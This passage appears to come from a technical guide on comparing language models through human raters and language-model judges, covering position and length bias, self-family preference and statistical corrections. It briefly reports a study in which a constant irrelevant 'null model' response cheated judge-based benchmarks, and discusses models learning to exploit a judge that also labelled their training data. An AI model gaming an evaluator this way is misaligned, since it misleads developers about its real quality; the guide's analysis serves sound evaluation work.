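Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token story, so three minutes isn't enough. Giving raters 15 minutes would cost roughly five times as much per judgment at the same hourly pay. The extra time would probably help with the reading task, whose correct labels came from people without a time limit, but Wen and colleagues did not test how false approvals vary with the time allowed.

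Experts can spot errors that others miss, but they are scarce and expensive, and they miss errors too. The programming raters knew Python well and still approved nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. For specialized questions, it makes more sense to have an expert check a sample of answers than to have experts cast every vote.

Tools help raters when they check for the kind of error an answer contains. A tool that verifies quotations can catch an invented passage, but not a real one taken out of context. The programming raters could run code, but the trained model's incorrect programs often passed the few tests the raters wrote. A larger set of tests, written in advance by someone else, would have caught many of these programs, but would have required preparing tests for every problem.

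Extra work can also discourage raters from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. When they had to supply a correction for each label they marked as wrong, they left more errors in place. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. So a team should let raters flag a suspect claim with one click and have someone else investigate it.

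### Separate questions and later judgments

Asking raters "Is it correct?" separately from "Which do you prefer?" stops a pleasant tone from openly outweighing a factual error, but the tone can still influence their answers about correctness, as Hosking and colleagues' results show. It is better to have different people answer the two questions, and to show those checking correctness the individual claims without the surrounding style. This requires a second panel and extra work to extract the claims.

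Breaking quality into many questions can make judgments worse. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared detailed scoring rubrics written by experts with simple pairwise choices, using outputs that researchers had constructed to have a set order of quality. Rubrics took a median of 4.73 minutes and pairwise choices 1.92, yet the rank correlation with the intended order was 0.15 for rubrics and 0.91 for pairwise choices. But about 66% of the pairwise choices' advantage over chance was associated with length. If the better outputs were usually longer, raters could have got the order right partly by favouring length, so the result doesn't show that they would recognize a better answer that was short.

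A delayed judgment is one that people give after they have used an answer. Someone who has cooked a recipe or acted on advice knows more about it than someone who has only read it, and days of use may reveal an irritating habit of the model that a single answer does not. But many people won't reply, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. Most will also have followed only one of the two answers, so the team loses the direct comparison and needs many more people. Delayed judgments therefore suit a trial before release better than they suit choosing among checkpoints.

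### Looking for the bias in the votes

The team can also examine what its raters have been rewarding. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (ICLR 2026) describes a way to find the features raters reward without guessing them in advance. It uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break a text's internal representation into separate features. In seven data sets, a small number of human-interpretable features accounted for most of the preference signal.

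Finding that a feature affects preferences doesn't settle whether to correct for it. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that made reward models less dependent on length. Both methods also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer answer.

### Combining quick votes with careful ones

Careful judgments are too expensive to collect for every pair, but a team can collect them for a random subset and use them to correct the estimate from quick votes. Suppose B wins 56% of quick votes on 1,000 pairs. For 200 of these pairs, chosen at random, the team also gets a verdict from people with enough time, relevant knowledge and tools to judge carefully. B wins 55% of the quick votes on this subset but only 47% of the careful verdicts. That difference lowers the estimate for all 1,000 pairs by 8 points, from 56% to 48%.

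If the quick and careful verdicts differ on 12% of the subset, the estimate has a margin of about ±5.2 points, compared with ±6.9 for the 200 careful verdicts alone. If they differ on 24%, the quick votes barely narrow the margin, and the team would do better to buy additional careful verdicts. In either case B's apparent lead disappears, and the team would need a larger careful sample to find out which model is better.

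## Using language models as judges

Careful human comparisons are slow and expensive, so most published win rates now come from a language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) paid annotators $25 an hour to compare responses on five criteria and explain each choice. Each comparison took about 12 minutes and cost about $5. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges, the most expensive of which cost $5 per million input tokens, or one cent for a 2,000-token comparison.

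Three benchmarks made the method popular. On MT-Bench, the judge usually scores each answer out of ten. AlpacaEval's judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Arena-Hard-Auto makes similar comparisons on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena. A team choosing between two models should have the judge compare the models' answers directly, for the same reasons as with human raters.

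### Writing the prompt and reading the verdict

The judge's prompt should contain the user's request, the two responses under neutral labels, the criteria human raters would get, a tie option and a required format for the verdict. The team should use one exact version of the judge throughout, set the temperature to 0 and save every raw reply.

The format of a judge's answer matters because software has to extract the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues' twelve judges followed the required format 76.9% of the time, and a program that accepted looser formatting recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. How the software handles verdicts it can't read can change the result. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate each case, and accuracy rose by up to 32 points. But their software had counted every unreadable opening verdict as a vote for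 the first response, without recording how often this happened, so they do not attribute the gain to the debate.

The ranking of judges also depends on the prompt's wording. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three versions of their prompt, and the same judge came first under all three in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion. The team should choose its wording using pairs that are not in the final test.

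Asking the judge for reasons doesn't reliably improve its verdicts. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, it raised average scores slightly when the judge assessed all five criteria at once, and lowered them when the judge assessed each criterion separately. The reasons are also poor evidence that a verdict is right. When a verdict was wrong according to the human label, the judge still argued for it clearly enough that people who read only the explanation could identify the verdict 87% of the time.

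### Judging each pair in both orders

Many judges favour responses shown in a particular position. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of wins for one position departed from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, which chose the response in the same position about 69% of the time.

Which position a judge favours can depend on the prompt's layout. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare pairs of summaries of news articles, with the article placed either before or after both summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the two summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs.

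A judge can have little average position bias and still change many verdicts when the order of the responses is swapped, because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. In Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B had almost no average bias but kept only 68% of its verdicts after the swap.

The team should judge every pair twice, once in each order, and score each verdict as 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The pair's score is the average of the two scores. Suppose B wins in both orders on 420 of 1,000 pairs, A wins in both on 330, and the other 250 split. B's win rate is (420 + 125) / 1,000 = 54.5%. Dropping the split pairs would raise it to 56% and hide that the judge's verdict changed with the order on a quarter of the pairs. The team should report the share of split verdicts alongside the win rate.

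Letting the judge call a tie can make its verdicts less dependent on the order of the options, but not always by itself. In Zarei and colleagues' basic set-up, a tie option increased the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts in six of eight settings, often because the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. When the judge assessed each criterion separately, inconsistency fell by 44% to 65% if it also wrote an analysis before choosing and could call a tie. But the judge then picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and most of the others were ties. Ties may be the right verdict for similar summaries, but they leave fewer decisive verdicts with which to detect a small lead.

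### How well judges agree with people

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments. Their best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with MT-Bench's expert votes 85% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.51. They attribute the gap between these figures to chance agreement, but that can't fully explain it, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77 if chance agreement among three options were a third.

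The rest probably comes from ties. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of 0.51 would then correspond to about 67% agreement over all comparisons. Mikhailov and colleagues also found that judges call far fewer ties than people do. So a judge can be good at picking the winner when there is one, but still pick a winner when people see a tie.

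A judge's performance on one benchmark is a poor guide to its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. Yang and colleagues tested judges on four data sets and found that none was best overall. They also found that newer releases of MiniMax models were not reliably better judges than the releases just before them. If a team changes its judge, it should score A and B again instead of comparing the new judge's results with the old judge's.

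A judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable, so repeatability does not show that a judge is accurate. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of the judges that Norman and colleagues ran several times, with a reliability of 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

The team therefore has to validate the judge against human votes on about 200 randomly chosen pairs of answers from A and B, just as it would validate a reward model. It should also check whether the judge declares ties about as often as people do.

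### Order effects in close pairs

A judge that often changes its verdict when the order of two texts is swapped can still rank texts well. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six small models compare pairs from two sets of 200 school texts that people had already rated. The swap changed verdicts mostly on pairs with similar human ratings. In an extreme case, Gemma 3 4B kept only 22% of its verdicts on one set, yet its ranking had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4-nano kept 78% and had a correlation of 0.69.

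The Bradley–Terry model helps explain this. If two texts' ratings differ by Δ, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood of the ratings by |Δ|. A reversal is therefore almost as likely as the original verdict when the texts have similar ratings, but is strong evidence of an error when the ratings are far apart. Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, overall consistency correlated with ranking quality at 0.56, which was not significant, while consistency on the pairs furthest apart correlated at 0.90. The sample is small and used school texts rather than chatbot answers, but the result is a good reason not to reject a judge for its flip rate alone.

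A judge's success at ranking 200 texts is less reassuring for a team comparing models A and B, because pairs that are far apart in quality determine most of the ranking. A and B share a starting model, so many of their answers may be almost equally good, and how the judge treats close pairs could decide the win rate. Judging each pair in both orders stops position from favouring either model, but it doesn't correct for a judge that settles close calls by picking the longer answer.

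### Do judges still prefer longer answers?

Norman and colleagues found almost no sign that language-model judges favor longer answers. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in the answers' length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They conclude that length bias is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023, at least with their one prompt and with most models' reasoning switched off or restricted.

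Zarei and colleagues found the opposite with summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs in which the judge picked a winner, although winners averaged only 13 or 14 words longer than losers. When the researchers made every summary about a tenth of its article's length, the longer one still won 57%.

Mikhailov and colleagues compared language-model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Over all comparisons, the judges favoured the longer response 64.9% of the time and the annotators 60.2%. When an annotator called a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time.

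Differences between the texts could explain part of the conflict. Summaries of the same article are often near-paraphrases, and people saw no difference in quality between the summaries in pairs they called ties. Length can influence judgments of these summaries more than judgments on MT-Bench, where some answers are clearly better than others. The choice of judges is a less likely explanation, because all three studies included GPT-4o-mini. It had the highest correlation in Norman and colleagues' results, at only 0.010. In Mikhailov and colleagues' results, its preference for length exceeded people's by 11.3 points, more than any other judge's did.

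The way Norman and colleagues measured the effect may matter more. Longer answers are often better, so even an unbiased judge's preferences should usually correlate somewhat with length. The reported correlations are also suspiciously close to zero. With 2,391 pairs, sampling error would typically move a correlation by about 0.02, yet all 21 values lie between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The calculation may have combined both orders of each pair without reversing the sign of the length difference, which would cancel most of any real effect. Whatever the cause, these correlations are weak evidence that judges have stopped favouring length.

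This evidence doesn't establish that the judges were wrong to pick longer answers. A longer summary may include another important fact, and Zarei and colleagues collected no human labels. Mikhailov and colleagues' evidence is stronger because it includes human labels. On overall quality, judges and people favoured the longer response about equally when the two differed in length by less than 25%, but judges favoured it by 9.1 points more than people did when it was at least twice as long. However, only one annotator labelled each pair, and one response may have been better in some pairs counted as ties.

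Experiments that change the length of answers directly can separate the effects of padding and content. *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes an experiment in which judges saw some answers expanded mostly with filler and others with part of the content cut. Claude slightly preferred the original to the padded version and picked the complete answer over the cut one 96% of the time. All five judges tested could recognize completeness. Yang and colleagues added a harmless generic passage to responses and found a strong bias towards the padded version in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.547) and a weaker one in the MiniMax models (about 0.13). So judges favour longer answers partly because they contain more, and some judges also reward padding.

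The team can measure a judge's bias towards longer answers on its validation pairs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) takes the judge's accuracy on pairs where people preferred the longer answer and subtracts its accuracy on pairs where they preferred the shorter one. A clearly positive result means the judge leans towards longer answers more than people do.

Even a moderate bias toward longer responses can decide a close comparison between two models. In a study by Mikhailov and colleagues, annotators called ties on overall quality in 13.8% of pairs. When language model judges picked a winner in those pairs, they chose the longer response 69.5% of the time. If one model's answers were always longer and the judge never called a tie, that model would gain about 2.7 points of win rate from these pairs, compared with an even split.

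### Win rates at equal length

A common correction estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = σ( θ + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + ψ · γ ).

Here θ is the model's general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length is associated with winning. The tanh function flattens out, so extra length matters less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. In the last term, γ is the difficulty of each prompt and ψ is how strongly difficulty affects this model compared with the baseline. After the regression is fitted, ΔL is set to zero and the predicted probabilities are averaged over all 805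 prompts.

Suppose θ is −0.2, φ is 0.6, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. If we ignore the prompt term, the model's predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.2 + 0.6 × 0.76) = 56%. If the two answers were the same length, it would be σ(−0.2) = 45%, which puts the model behind the baseline.

The correction makes AlpacaEval harder to manipulate. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its corrected rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

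But the regression can hide real improvements in quality. If B has learned to add a worked example that users need, its better answers will also be its longer ones, and the regression may attribute B's wins to length. Having people compare some pairs of similar length can help, but the most useful check is to ask them whether the extra text in the longer answers is worth reading.

The correction can also inflate a bad model's score. If a developer truncated the model's worst answers, the regression could attribute their losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. Dubois and colleagues reduce this risk with a weak penalty on the length coefficient φ, which makes the regression attribute poor performance to the model first.

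When one model's answers are nearly always longer, few pairs have similar lengths, so the estimated win rate at equal length depends mostly on the shape of the regression curve. To compare A with B, the team should fit the regression to direct comparisons between them, using the difference in length between their answers, and also report the raw win rate.

### Favouring the judge's own family

A judge may also prefer text from its own model family. Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more a judge favoured a related model's responses than people did, then subtracted the same excess for six unrelated judges. Nine of twelve combinations showed a preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points. But the pattern was irregular. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but disfavoured those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B slightly disfavoured its own.

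*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a similar correction, removing differences that also appeared in ratings by people or by judges from other families, and found no significant preference for a judge's own family in any of three families. Both results could be right, since the studies used different models and languages. Both studies controlled for answer quality. Without that control, a judge may favor its family's answers only because they are better, a problem that *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also discusses.

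A judge's preference for its own model family should matter less when comparing A and B than when comparing models from different companies, because A and B come from the same starting model. A judge from another family is still safer, as with reward models.

### A constant answer that won

A response can get a high score from a language model judge without answering the prompt. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant response to every prompt. It got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

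The researchers designed the response to cheat, so the result doesn't imply that ordinary models win this way. The same text also may not work on newer judges. But length control didn't stop the response from winning. A team can catch this trick by searching for identical answers to different prompts. A model that has learned subtler ways to get high scores from a judge is harder to catch, and this is a risk whenever the judge also helped to train the model.

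### When the same judge labels and scores

If the language model that labelled B's training pairs also judges A against B, B learns that model's mistakes from the labels, and the judge then rewards B for repeating them.

Suppose people have no preference between A and B overall, but on 20% of prompts B has learned to add something that the labelling model favours and people don't care about, such as a closing summary. If the judge prefers B on 80% of those prompts and on half of the rest, B's win rate is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 56%. Swapping the order in which the judge sees the answers would not remove this false lead.

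*Preference Leakage* (2025) provides indirect evidence from models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. The average score for judges' bias towards these models was 23.6% when the writer and judge were the same model, 8.9% when they came from the same series, and 2.8% when they came from different series in one family. Preference labels carry less of a model's style than whole responses do, so the effect on B could be smaller.

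Using an unrelated judge helps, but it doesn't guarantee independent errors. Mikhailov and colleagues' five best judges agreed with each other more than with people (kappas of 0.46 and 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families did.

Shared errors also limit what a panel of judges can do. A majority vote of those five did slightly worse than the best single judge. Taking repeated votes from one judge also helps little. When Yang and colleagues took five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model instead of one, its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

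### When a judge can replace people

As with a reward model, the main risk is that the judge's errors favour A or B. It is reasonable to rely on a judge alone if:

- it had no part in labelling the training data, supplying rewards or choosing checkpoints
- nearly all the answers are readable, and the team itself counts the others as losses
- B's win rate according to the judge is close to its win rate according to people on a random sample of the same pairs
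- the same model wins with a second, unrelated judge and among pairs of similar length.

The smaller one model's lead over another, the closer the judge's win rate must be to the human win rate. If the judge and people disagree on 20% of 200 validation pairs and neither calls ties, the difference between their win rates has a margin of error of about ±6 points. A sample of this size can therefore support a judge's finding that model B wins 65% of the time, but not a finding of 53%, which is only 3 points above an even split.

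A validated judge is also useful for comparing checkpoints of one model, because much of the judge's bias may cancel out. The team should validate the judge again if the model's style changes noticeably.

### Correcting the judge with a human sample

When the lead is too small to trust the judge alone, the team can combine its verdicts with the human sample. The last section corrected quick human votes by adding the whole difference between careful and quick votes. With a less accurate judge, a partial correction is more precise:

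estimate = H + λ(J − j),

where H is B's win rate according to people on the sample, j is its win rate according to the judge on the same sample, and J is its win rate according to the judge on all pairs. The weight λ determines how much the judge contributes. At λ = 0 the team uses only the human votes, and at λ = 1 it makes the full correction from the last section. The best value is about the correlation between human and judge verdicts when both are equally variable.

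Suppose the judge picks B in 57% of 2,000 pairs. In a random 300 of them, the judge picks B in 58% and people pick it in 52%, and the two agree on 80% of pairs. With win rates near 50% and no ties, the correlation between the judge's votes and the human votes is about 2 × 0.80 − 1 = 0.6. The estimate of B's human win rate is then 52 + 0.6 × (57 − 58) = 51.4%, with a margin of ±4.7 points. The human votes alone would have a margin of ±5.7 points. The judge's votes alone would have a margin of only ±2.2 points, which would make B's lead look clearly significant.

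A judge replaces few human votes unless it agrees with people very often. The table shows the most that unlimited judge verdicts could add to 200 human votes, under the same assumptions.

| Agreement with people | Correlation | 200 human votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.36 | 230 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 392 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1,053 |

The first row is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports 68.34% agreement between a model's labels and human preferences in comparisons involving a version of GPT-4. A related limit applies to judges of correctness. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) reports that earlier work showed that when a judge is only as accurate as the model it evaluates, such corrections can at best halve the number of true labels needed.

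The choice of correction also matters. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several, using human labels on 10% of the pairs. The uncorrected win rates were consistently biased. A correction based on the judge's estimated error rates, like the one used for raters' approval rates in the last section, gave intervals too wide to be useful. Methods that weight the judge's verdicts, as the formula above does, gave intervals that contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Those intervals still averaged 27 to 30 points wide, so a small human sample can remove the bias but still leave the winner uncertain.

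The pairs that people judge have to be a random sample. If they include only pairs on which the model gave split verdicts, the correction will reflect the model's errors on close calls and miss its confident mistakes. The correction also moves the estimate towards what the raters would choose, including any shared liking for length or flattery.

A team can't validate a judge once and then let human votes dwindle to almost nothing. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if the chance of collecting a human vote on a pair of models falls towards zero, the estimate of their win rate can't keep improving at the usual rate, even with a fixed judge available. People's preferences vary in ways that the judge's verdicts don't capture, and only more human votes can supply that information.
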